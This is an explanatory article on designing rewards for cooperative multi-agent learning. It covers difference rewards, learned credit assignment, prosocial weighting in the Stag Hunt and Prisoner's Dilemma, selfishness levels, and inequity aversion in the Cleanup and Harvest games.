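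For the same reason, difference rewards do not rule out poor equilibria. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the Nash equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of the team objective, meaning that no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own action. If the team objective in the Stag Hunt is the sum of the two payoffs, neither agent can raise it alone when both forage, so joint foraging remains an equilibrium under both the shared reward and the difference reward.

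### A crowded bar

Wolpert and Tumer compared rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only if it isn't too crowded. Every week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the team, a value that peaks at six visitors, and the team objective was the sum over the seven nights. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night and updated the estimate for the night it had just attended. It chose nights with high estimates more often, and its choices became less random over time.

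There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold, so the best arrangement is for six agents to attend on each of six nights and the other 132 to attend on the seventh. This is worth about 13.2 in total, while 24 agents on every night would be worth only 3.1.

One natural reward divides each night's value equally among the agents who attended. An agent on the crowded night then receives almost nothing and could get 0.31 by moving to a night with six others. Its move would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, but the other visitors would bear most of the loss. If agents keep moving for this reason, they end up spread evenly at 24 a night, where no single agent gains by moving.

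With difference rewards, the same agent would get −0.03 for moving and almost 0 for staying, so it would stay. A shared reward would also drop by 0.03 if the agent moved, but the agent would have to detect that drop while 167 others were also changing their plans.

Wolpert and Tumer averaged their results over 50 runs. Under equal division, the team did badly and got worse as the agents learned. The shared reward and the difference reward both led to the best arrangement, but the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In another version, where only one night counted, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. When the researchers varied the number of agents in that version, the shared reward worked well after 2,000 weeks in small groups but increasingly badly in larger ones, while size affected the difference reward much less.

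Agents given the shared reward learned slowly but eventually found the best arrangement, so the experiment supports the case against that reward only on speed. Equal division failed because each agent could learn what was good for itself, but that was bad for the team.

### What the designer has to know

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula or simulator for the team objective that also works for situations that never happened. The calculation also requires information about the other agents' actions, though sometimes only a little. For a robot inspecting sites, it requires only whether another robot is at the same site. In the bar problem, it requires only the attendance on the agent's own night, because the terms for the other six nights cancel, whereas the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven.

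It is harder to know what else an agent's action changed. Wolpert and Tumer's method takes the actual outcome, resets the agent's action and everything that depended on it to fixed values, and recalculates the team objective. It doesn't predict how events would have unfolded without the agent, so the designer doesn't need a model of how the system behaves, but does need to know which parts of the outcome depended on the agent.

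A difference reward can teach an agent the wrong choice if the designer misjudges how that agent affects others. Wolpert and Tumer changed the bar problem so that each leader had two followers who always attended on the leader's night. Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, and the team gets 1 if a leader and its followers attend on night 1 and nothing if they attend on night 0. Resetting the leader and both followers to night 0 gives the leader a difference reward of 1 − 0 = 1 for picking night 1, which is the right choice. If the designer forgets the followers and resets only the leader, the calculation compares the real outcome with one in which the leader attends on night 0 and its followers on night 1. That can never happen, but the formula for the team objective still gives it a value. If the value is 2, the leader's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0,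 so it learns to pick night 0.

In a test where the formula made such mistakes as harmful as possible, teams started badly and got worse when the system guessed at random which agents followed each leader. After 500 weeks, the researchers let the system revise its guesses by finding, for each agent, the two others whose attendance correlated most with its own. Performance quickly rose to the best possible level. The correlations were easy to find because followers copied their leaders exactly. In messier settings, two agents' actions might correlate only because both respond to the same event.

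A rough guess about what an agent affects can be good enough, though. Wolpert and Tumer also describe simulations of a communication network in which each router's difference reward relied on such a guess. The network carried more traffic than one whose routers always had exact shortest-path information, because shortest-path routing doesn't account for the congestion each router causes for others.

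### Estimating credit instead of calculating it

Later methods often learn the values that Wolpert and Tumer calculated from a known formula. Du and colleagues describe COMA, a 2018 method in which a neural network learns to estimate the team's return for any joint action. COMA scores an agent's action by taking the estimate for that action and subtracting the average estimate over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by its policy's probability of taking each one. This average replaces the fixed default. Suppose robots 2 and 3 are at A and B, and robot 1 chooses among A, B and C with equal probability. The team would cover 2, 2 or 3 sites, for an average of 2.33, so going to C scores +0.67 and going to A scores −0.33.

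Another approach keeps the shared reward but estimates the team's value by combining a separate estimate for each agent. VDN, for example, adds the individual estimates together. QMIX can also combine them in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest estimate, and together those choices give the highest team estimate.

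This makes acting simple but limits what the estimates can represent. If two robots each choose between two sites, and covering different sites is worth 2 while covering the same site is worth 1, the better site for robot 1 depends on where robot 2 goes. Neither method can represent all four values, because in both, if switching robot 1's site raises the team's estimate for one choice by robot 2, it can't lower the estimate for the other. The robots may still learn to split up, but the team's estimated value will be wrong for at least one combination.

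Credit is even harder to assign when the team receives a single reward at the end of a long task. Kapoor and colleagues trained a network to divide that reward among the time steps and then among the agents. In a simulated battle of five soldiers against six, their method did better than two other ways of spreading the reward over time, but worse than a hand-designed reward that gave agents credit for damage throughout the battle.

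Kapoor and colleagues argue that their method is a form of potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. But the potential in their proof depends on the team's final reward as well as the current state, and it does not return to 0 at the end. The added rewards therefore sum to the agent's share of the final reward rather than to a constant. If an agent can increase its share without helping the team, the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

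### One reward to judge the team, another to steer each agent

An agent with a clear reward may still do badly because it cannot plan far enough ahead to earn it. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem by separating two roles of reward. A reward evaluates policies, ranking them by how much each would earn, and it also guides the agent's behavior, because the agent uses it to estimate which actions are best. Singh and other researchers had already separated these roles for single agents.

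Liu and colleagues call the number that judges the team the objective reward, and the one each agent plans with its guidance reward. In the terms used so far, these are the team objective and the agent's internal reward. Their "multiagent optimal rewards problem" is to choose a guidance reward for each agent so that the team earns as much objective reward as possible:

(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) = the choice of (R₁, …, Rₙ) that maximizes the expected value of U(h)

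Here h is the history that results when each agent i follows its guidance reward Rᵢ, and U(h) is its average objective reward per step. The best guidance rewards depend on the agents as well as the game, because agents that plan differently behave differently under the same reward.

If the candidate rewards include the objective reward, the best candidate can't do worse than giving every agent the objective reward. But searching for it may still not be worthwhile, because the search uses computing time that the agents could have spent planning. Liu and colleagues therefore compared teams that used the same total computing time per decision.

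They used two games, each with two agents that could not communicate:

- **Food-Shelter** took place on a grid of seven rows and five columns, with a shelter in the middle of the bottom row and five walled corridors at the top. Food appeared at the end of one corridor and, once gathered, reappeared in another. The shelter broke with probability 0.3 at each step and stayed broken until an agent repaired it. The team got 1 for each piece of food and −1 for each step with a broken shelter. Ideally, one agent would gather food while the other looked after the shelter.
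- **Pursuit** took place on a five-by-five grid, where the agents earned 1 by trapping a fleeing prey in a corner. They had to work together but had no obvious reason to take different roles.

Both agents could see the whole grid and knew the rules, and each predicted its partner's actions from what the partner had done before. They chose actions by simulating between 50 and 500 possible futures, each two to eight steps long. Each agent's guidance reward was

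guidance reward = objective reward + θ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent was last in its current location. The bracket is 0 if the agent was there one step ago and 0.9 if it was there ten steps ago. With a positive θ, the agent prefers places it hasn't visited recently, and with a negative θ, it avoids them. The coefficient started at 0, and a learning algorithm adjusted it in whatever direction seemed to raise the objective reward.

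Liu and colleagues compared three systems. In the first, both agents planned with the objective reward alone. In the second, each agent learned its own θ. In the third, the agents learned a single shared θ.

In both games, the two systems that learned guidance rewards did better than the one that used only the objective reward, at every level of computing time. In Food-Shelter, separate coefficients worked best, a shared one did slightly worse, and the objective reward alone did far worse. In Pursuit, the shared coefficient worked best, probably because the agents didn't need different roles and a single coefficient was easier to learn.

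The two agents in Food-Shelter usually learned exploration coefficients (θ) of opposite sign. A slightly positive θ led one agent to search the corridors for food, and a slightly negative θ kept the other near the shelter. Nobody assigned these roles, and both agents started with the same guidance reward. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, a shorter conference version of the work, adds that the team earned less in runs where the coefficients did not separate this way.

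The short planning range helps explain why an agent that already knows the objective would benefit from a reward for exploring. The food is at least six moves from the shelter. If an agent at the shelter looks only three steps ahead, none of its simulated futures includes food, so the objective reward gives it no reason to head up any corridor. A small bonus for visiting unfamiliar places keeps it moving until food comes within range.

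Liu and colleagues made planning harder by adding an action that let an agent stay where it was. Staying put was useful at the shelter but wasted a food gatherer's time. In one setting, food gatherers that planned with the objective reward stayed put 1,113 times in 5,000 steps, compared with 185 times for those with learned guidance rewards. Learned guidance also helped with each of the seven methods the researchers tried for predicting a partner's actions, including some poor ones.

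With the deepest planning, however, agents that used only the objective reward divided the roles at least as well as agents with learned guidance. Liu and colleagues explain that a different guidance reward can help only bounded agents (those with limited computing power or knowledge), and they say that the agents had no planning bounds at the greatest depth. That is slightly overstated, since these agents looked only eight steps ahead and still had to guess what their partner would do. Still, the result suggests that a larger bonus for exploring is a substitute for foresight, so a designer should reconsider the bonus when the agents improve.

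A later method, LIIR (Du and colleagues, 2019), applies a similar idea to agents that learn policies by trial and error. Each agent receives the team's payoff plus a learned reward of its own, which the system adjusts to increase the team's payoff. With either method, an agent's internal reward can rise when the team objective does not. For example, a food gatherer with a positive θ earns extra internal reward for visiting an old, empty corridor. Continued testing against the team objective keeps this in check.

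### Does sharing the catch help hunters?

Rewarding every agent for the team's success can weaken coordination, even though they all benefit from that success. In *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), Zhao, Tang and colleagues compared simulated predators that shared the reward for a catch with predators that were rewarded individually. Both learned to chase prey, but the individually rewarded predators coordinated robustly and outperformed those that shared. Their advantage was greatest when the prey was hard to catch, the group was large and the penalty for moving was high.

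Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this to free riding. A predator that hangs back avoids the effort of chasing but still gets its reward if the others succeed. Suppose four predators each receive 1 for any catch, and one predator's help raises the chance of a catch by 0.1, but the effort reduces its own reward by 0.2. Its help is worth 0.4 to the group, more than the 0.2 lost to effort, but only 0.1 to itself, so it does better by hanging back. If all four reason this way, none of them hunts. Zhao and colleagues found that coordinated hunting with shared rewards was not a Nash equilibrium, and that its benefits stopped growing at a small group size.

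A free rider has correctly learned that effort lowers its own reward, unlike a lazy agent that has failed to notice its own usefulness. In this example, each predator's reward differs from the team objective because it counts only that predator's gain from a catch and its own effort. If each predator instead received the team objective, meaning all four predators' gains minus all their effort, joining the hunt would raise its reward by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, removing the incentive to free ride. The predators would still have to detect that gain among the effects of everyone else's actions, which would be harder in a larger group.

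Individual rewards avoid both problems if a predator's best way to make its own catch also helps the group. For example, a predator may improve its own chances by blocking an escape route the others have left open. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when animals share food, the sharing may be a by-product of hunting together rather than the reason they coordinate.

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui and colleagues came to a different conclusion about sharing. Their simulated predators could do little more than learn which situations and actions led to reward. They learned to hunt together when the prey was hard to catch alone and the predators shared the food after a successful hunt. According to Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), the researchers wanted to explain why crocodiles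 and fish, as well as lions and chimpanzees, hunt cooperatively.

Group size may explain part of the disagreement. Tsutsui's model had only a few predators, while individual rewards had their biggest advantage in Zhao and colleagues' larger groups, where each predator has less influence on the outcome and more companions to rely on. The findings on hard-to-catch prey are more difficult to reconcile, since such prey strengthened the case for individual rewards in one study and encouraged predators that shared food to cooperate in the other.

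## How much should an agent care about the others' payoffs?

An agent can learn from its own payoff, as a lone forager does, or from everyone's. For two agents, a designer can choose any mixture of the two by setting a prosocial weight α:

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is its partner's, and Uᵢ is the agent's internal reward. At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 0.5 it counts both payoffs equally, so it learns from half the team's total. At α = 1 it ignores its own payoff. The weight α matters only when the two payoffs differ, since any mixture of 3 and 3 is 3.

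### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent's internal reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5α |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5α | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a defector when 5α > 1, which means α > 0.2. It is better against a cooperator when 5 − 5α < 3, which means α > 0.4.

The thresholds differ because cooperating with a defector gives the partner more for each point the agent loses. It lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, from 1 to 5. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, from 0 to 3. An agent that cares a little about its partner's payoff will therefore cooperate with a defector while still exploiting a cooperator.

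When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At α = 0.3, cooperating with a defector is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 1, but defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.5 and cooperating is worth 3. In the two stable outcomes, one agent cooperates for a payoff of 0 and the other defects for 5. Their total of 5 is better than the 2 from mutual defection but worse than the 6 from mutual cooperation, and the game doesn't determine which agent gets 0. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, cooperating with probability 5α − 1. At α = 0.3, they each cooperate half the time and get an average payoff of 2.25.

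An agent that puts a weight above 0.4 on its partner's payoff prefers to cooperate whatever the partner does, so two such agents cooperate. If one is paired with a selfish agent, it still cooperates, and the selfish agent exploits it.

### How the weight moves a basin of attraction

The Stag Hunt already has a good equilibrium, so the weight on others' payoffs serves a different purpose there. With the earlier payoffs of 2, 1 and −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 0.75.

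At α = 0.5, hunting alone gives an internal reward of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Foraging while the partner hunts also gives −0.5, because the agent now counts its partner's loss. If the partner hunts with probability p, the expected internal reward is 2p − 0.5(1 − p) for hunting and −0.5p + (1 − p) for foraging. Hunting is better when p is above 0.375, which is half the threshold for a selfish agent. For any weight α in this game, the threshold is 0.75(1 − α).

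In the simple learning model from the first section, the agents end up hunting if both agents' starting beliefs are above their own thresholds, and foraging if both are below. The table shows how often each case arises when starting beliefs are again independent and uniform.

| Agents | Both start above | Both start below | On opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one at α = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
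| Both at α = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

The first two columns give the share of starting points that lead to each of the two outcomes regardless of the learning rule. Making one agent prosocial halves the share that is certain to lead to foraging, and making both prosocial halves it again.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version for two-action Stag Hunts. Let h be the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone, with h > c ≥ m > g. The confidence an agent needs before it hunts is

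p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

This falls as α rises. Joint hunting remains an equilibrium at every weight, because each agent gets less than h in every other outcome. Raising either agent's weight therefore enlarges the basin of joint hunting. By the theorem, if one agent's weight is high enough, learning can settle only on joint hunting.

"High enough" means at least (m − g)/(c − g). In the game above, a forager gets 1 whatever its partner does, so c equals m and the formula gives a weight of 1. The agent would have to ignore its own payoff, and even then, if its partner were certain to forage, hunting would only tie with foraging. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, a weight of one third is enough, because a lone hunter now raises its partner's payoff from 1 to 3.

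### Why one prosocial agent may be enough

A prosocial agent will sometimes hunt when a selfish agent, equally unsure whether its partner will hunt, would forage. Its partner sees it hunting, becomes more confident and eventually hunts too, purely out of self-interest. Both then receive a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so a designer who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff may still want to make it prosocial.

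Caring about the partner's payoff lowers the agent's own payoff at first. While the agent hunts beside a forager, it receives −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3 a round. Once the partner also hunts, the agent receives 1 more a round than it would by foraging. If the partner takes 10 rounds to start hunting, the agent needs another 30 to break even. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that selfishness is the better policy if the partner does not adapt enough.

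*Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) describes a similar effect among players who route traffic through a shared network. A single altruist can greatly increase its own payoff, but only if the others believe it will stay altruistic and change their routes as a result. A learning agent can adapt to an altruistic partner without any belief about the partner's motives, as long as it has enough experience of what the partner does.

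Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea with policy-gradient learners, comparing weights of 0 and 0.5 on the other agent's payoff. Pairs of selfish agents did poorly when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

### Groups of five

How much a single prosocial agent helps depends on how many partners each agent has. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played the Stag Hunt with all its neighbors at once. In a star network, where four outer agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and even several sometimes didn't help.

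The payoffs suggest why. An outer agent in the star has only one partner, so if the center hunts, the outer agent should hunt too. In the fully connected network, each agent has four partners. With a payoff of −2 for hunting alone, a selfish agent gains from hunting only if more than three quarters of its partners hunt, so one committed hunter is not enough on its own. Even with three committed hunters, each of the other two agents would be indifferent between hunting and foraging if the other foraged.

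Prosocial weights failed more completely in the weak-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort decides how well their joint project does. Each agent's payoff is

A × (lowest effort in the group) − (its own effort)

where A is a multiplier. When A is above 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if all five agents choose it, and the best one is 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed each agent's payoff with the group's average, but the group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

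A prosocial weight can only magnify a benefit that an action brings to others. When a project's outcome depends on the lowest effort, an agent that raises its effort helps the others only if it is the sole agent at the lowest level. Otherwise the project does no better and the extra effort only lowers the agent's own payoff, however large the prosocial weight. If five agents start by choosing their efforts at random, the lowest effort averages about 0.6, so most of them first learn that effort is wasted.

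### Grids and Atari Pong

In the small games, hunting is a single action. Peysakhovich and Lerer also built four games in which cooperation takes a sequence of moves that the agents have to discover. Three took place on a five-by-five grid:

- **Markov Stag Hunt:** A plant pays 1 to the agent that collects it. A stag pays 5 to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
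- **Harvest:** A young plant pays 1 to the agent that picks it. A mature plant pays 2 to both agents, whoever picks it, so they do best by waiting.
- **Escalation:** The agents earn 1 each whenever they step together onto a lit square, after which a neighboring square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with its length.

The fourth game turned Atari Pong into a cooperative version of Escalation. Both agents earned 1 for every hit, and when one missed the ball, the other received a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far. The agents learned directly from the screen's pixels.

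Prosocial agents generally coordinated better in all four games, though larger penalties for failure made coordination less likely. A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, an agent that moves at random often finds a mature plant, and if one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait too. At α = 0.5, a young plant is worth only 0.5 to the agent that picks it, while a mature one is still worth 2.

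In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag usually reaches one agent while the other is elsewhere. The agent it reaches loses points and, even if prosocial, learns to avoid the stag. When both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to go and help the other. In another version, the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because they so rarely reached it together by chance. A prosocial weight makes a joint success worth more to an agent, but the agents still have to succeed together by chance before they can learn from it.

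### When more concern makes everyone worse off

At α = 0.5, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if its partner gains more than it loses. Above 0.5 this no longer holds. Suppose each orchard robot can carry crates for the other, which costs it 3 fruit and lets the other pick 1 more. At α = 0.8, carrying changes a robot's internal reward by 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so it carries. If both robots do this, each ends up with 2 fruit fewer than if both had minded their own baskets. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise a weight of at most one half for a pair. (In a group of n agents, counting everyone equally means giving the others a combined weight of (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.86 for seven agents.)

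With a weight of one half, concern for a partner can still keep both agents in a bad equilibrium. Suppose two robots each use an old or a new radio. They receive 2 each if both use the old one and 4 each if both use the new one. If only one switches to the new radio, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. A selfish robot does better with the new radio whatever its partner uses, so two selfish robots both switch and receive 4 each. At α = 0.5, switching alone is worth only 1.5, the average of 3 and 0, while staying with the old radio is worth 2. Neither robot gains by switching alone, so both using the old radio becomes an equilibrium.

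In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied such effects across whole classes of games by measuring how far the worst equilibrium can fall short of the best possible outcome. This gap grows as players become more altruistic in congestion games, where a road or server gets slower as more players use it, and in games where users split the cost of a facility. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) describes results like these as a sign that altruism can harm society.

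These are bounds on the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, so they do not show that altruism hurts in a typical game. Chen and colleagues also found a class in which altruism does not change the bound, and a simple kind of congestion game in which it improves the bound for ordinary Nash equilibria.

### Measuring how much concern a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, asked how much concern for the others' payoffs a game requires. They add *a* times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest *a* for which some outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a pure Nash equilibrium.

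The level is what a player gains by leaving the best outcome, divided by what the group loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the total falls by 1, from 6 to 5, so the level is 2/1 = 2. For two players, adding *a* times the total to each player's payoff is equivalent to a prosocial weight of *a*/(1 + 2*a*). A level of 2 gives a weight of 2/5 = 0.4, the higher of the two thresholds found earlier.

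The level can rise or fall with the number of players, depending on who benefits from cooperation. Apt and Schäfer analyze a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives every other player 2. The level is 1 for two players but only 1/19 for eleven, because each act of cooperation helps more players. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that is doubled and divided equally. The level in this game rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for a hundred, because each player gets back a smaller share of its own contribution.

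For some games the level is infinite. In one model of a shared resource, each player takes a fraction of it, and each unit taken is worth less the more the group takes. The group does best when it takes half in total. If two players take 0.25 each and one of them increases its share to 0.26, that player gains 24 times as much as the group loses. If it increases its share to only 0.251, it gains 249 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite level removes the incentive to take slightly more.

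Players can still come close to the best outcome when the selfishness level is infinite. In the same game, two selfish players in equilibrium achieve 89% of the best total payoff, and with a prosocial weight of 0.4 they achieve 99%. The selfishness level depends only on whether the best outcome is exactly an equilibrium, but a designer may be happy with an equilibrium that comes close to the best total payoff.

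Cooperation can still be hard to reach when the level is 0. The Stag Hunt has a level of 0 because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often makes the level infinite. With payoffs of 2, 1 and −2, joint foraging remains an equilibrium at any finite level, because an agent that switches to hunting alone lowers both its own payoff and the total.

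### Estimating the weight by training

Larger games rarely allow such calculations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the weight by training agents instead. They first trained groups on their own payoffs, then had each agent keep a gradually smaller share of its own payoff, with the rest divided equally among the others. They looked for the largest share an agent could keep while the group still matched its best performance.

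In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left in the patch. Selfish agents strip the patches bare. The group collected an average of 295 apples when each agent kept 0.33 of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the estimated limit on this share lay between 0.25 and 0.29. At these levels, an agent's own apple still counts about two and a half times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples.

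Willis and colleagues then trained new groups at the estimated levels, and in both games these did better than groups whose agents weighted everyone's rewards equally. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting, but the advantage fits the earlier finding that a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn the effect of its own actions. A third game, about picking mushrooms, required no concern for others. Selfish agents did badly only because they failed to learn about benefits that arrived much later, and sharing rewards made the results slightly worse.

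Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, also ended up well below equal weighting. Their robots had to cross a crowded grid without colliding. The researchers replaced a neighbor's actual reward with the highest reward the neighbor could have received given the robot's own move, because the actual reward depends heavily on what the neighbor does. They proved that a weight of one half leads to full cooperation in a simplified model, but tuning the weight experimentally gave 0.1675. With 64 robots on a 40-by-40 grid, the average number of steps fell from 180 to 151.

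### Language-model agents

Language models may still need added concern for others, because any tendency to cooperate that they learn from human writing can disappear when they are trained on their own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models this way in three social dilemmas, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its name and action labels disguised. In all three, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play.

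Agents had similar trouble in the Stag Hunt. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play the game repeatedly. The payoffs were 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunted stag, 1 when both hunted hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs, a selfish agent should hunt stag if it believes its partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Yet when both agents learned independently, 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30 per agent.

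The researchers then replaced one agent with a "shaper", which learns to steer its partner's learning. Every run now ended with both agents hunting stag, for an average payoff of 3.96 each. This result resembles Peysakhovich and Lerer's with one prosocial agent, but the shaper had no prosocial weight. In the Stag Hunt, its reward was its own payoff from the game (4, 3, 1 or 0), and its partner learned from the same set of payoffs.

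The shaper was trained over a longer horizon than its partner. The partner updated its policy after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total payoff from all five. The shaper also kept a running count of past outcomes. If its early stag hunting taught the partner to hunt stag later, the later payoffs reinforced the early moves. A selfish agent could therefore learn to take the initial losses that a prosocial weight makes easier to accept.

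Foresight was enough for cooperation in the Stag Hunt because both agents earned the most from the same outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a shaper that learned from its own payoff exploited its partner, earning 3.96 a round while the partner earned 0.10.

To get cooperation there, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Both agents then cooperated in every run. The shaper's average reward of 5.88 includes this bonus. Under the original game's payoffs, it earned only about 3, close to its partner's 2.86.

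When the shaper was given the sum of both payoffs, which amounts to a prosocial weight of one half, it cooperated while its partner defected. Under that reward, the shaper earns 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 for defecting against one. Against a defector, it earns 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it had no immediate reason to answer defection with defection. The bonus for mutual cooperation, by contrast, made cooperation attractive to the shaper only when its partner also cooperated, and left defection as the better reply to a defector.

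Piche and colleagues made an agent's concern for its partner conditional in another way, by adapting a learning rule called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. The rule multiplies the partner's advantage by a running total of the agent's past advantages, then adds the result to the agent's own advantage. It therefore reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing better than expected, and discourages them when it has been doing worse. This resembles a prosocial weight that rises and falls with the agent's past results and can turn negative, although each agent's reward is still its own payoff. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and a greedy agent that kept learning against a fixed copy of one failed to exploit it.

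## Which social motives have been built into agents, and what did they do?

An agent with a prosocial weight gains whenever its partner does, regardless of which of them has more or how the partner has behaved. People often care about both, and may resent falling behind, feel uneasy about getting too far ahead, or return favors and injuries. Researchers have built several of these motives into agents as shaping terms and tested many of them on the same two games, Cleanup and Harvest.

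### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five agents move around a grid and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 area around it. Agents can also fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1. Willis and colleagues used versions of these games to estimate prosocial weights. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the full rules.

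In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a distant river. Waste appears in the river on about half of all steps. Apples grow more slowly as it builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. The game starts with the river at that level, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. But cleaning itself earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. The resulting apples appear later in the field, where the other four agents may be waiting. Each agent therefore does better by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five do this, no apples grow.

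Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20, 50 or 200 steps, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. An agent that finds the last apple in a patch can take it and earn a reward of 1 immediately. Leaving it saves the patch only if the other agents leave it too, and they may get the apples that grow back.

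Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by changing the rules so that some agents had to cooperate and others could not. For example, they removed some agents' ability to clean. An individual agent gained by defecting, but everyone earned more when more agents cooperated.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained selfish agents on Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. At first, the agents had negative payoffs because they kept fining one another. They soon learned to stop but never to cooperate. In Cleanup, the groups ended up with an average total payoff of about −10.

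### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent loses reward when payoffs are unequal:

internal reward = payoff − b · (average amount by which others are ahead) − c · (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages are over all the other agents. An agent that is not ahead counts as 0 in the first average, and one that is not behind counts as 0 in the second. Suppose an agent has 6 apples and the others have 10, 8, 6 and 2. The others are ahead by an average of (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5 and behind by an average of 4/4 = 1. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with b = 5 and c = 0.05, which would give a penalty of 7.5 for having less than others, which they loosely call envy, and 0.05 for having more, which they loosely call guilt.

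Agents pick apples at different times, so the researchers compared running totals of their payoffs. At each step, a total shrinks by a fixed fraction before the new payoff is added. This helps explain how such a small guilt penalty can matter. If a total keeps 97% of its value from step to step, an agent that picks 0.1 apples more per step than each of the others builds up a lead of about 3.3. At c = 0.05, the penalty for this lead is 0.17 per step, more than the 0.1 the agent gains.

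The guilt penalty worked well in Cleanup. An agent loses reward if it picks apples while the others have few, and it can close the gap fastest by cleaning, which lets the others pick more. In groups where all five agents had this penalty, two consistently cleaned. The envy penalty did not help, because fines from an agent that has fallen behind do not make cleaning more attractive to the others.

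In Harvest, the envy penalty worked much better. Suppose an agent with only this penalty is level with three others and 8 behind a fourth. At b = 5, the penalty is 5 × 8/4 = 10. If the agent fines the fourth, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the other three, which adds a penalty of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75, but the fourth is no longer ahead. The agent's total loss drops from 10 to 4.75, so its internal reward rises even though its payoff falls. A single agent with this penalty was enough to keep the group harvesting sustainably. The guilt penalty helped only a little, since an agent's lead in Harvest depends heavily on which apples happen to be nearby.

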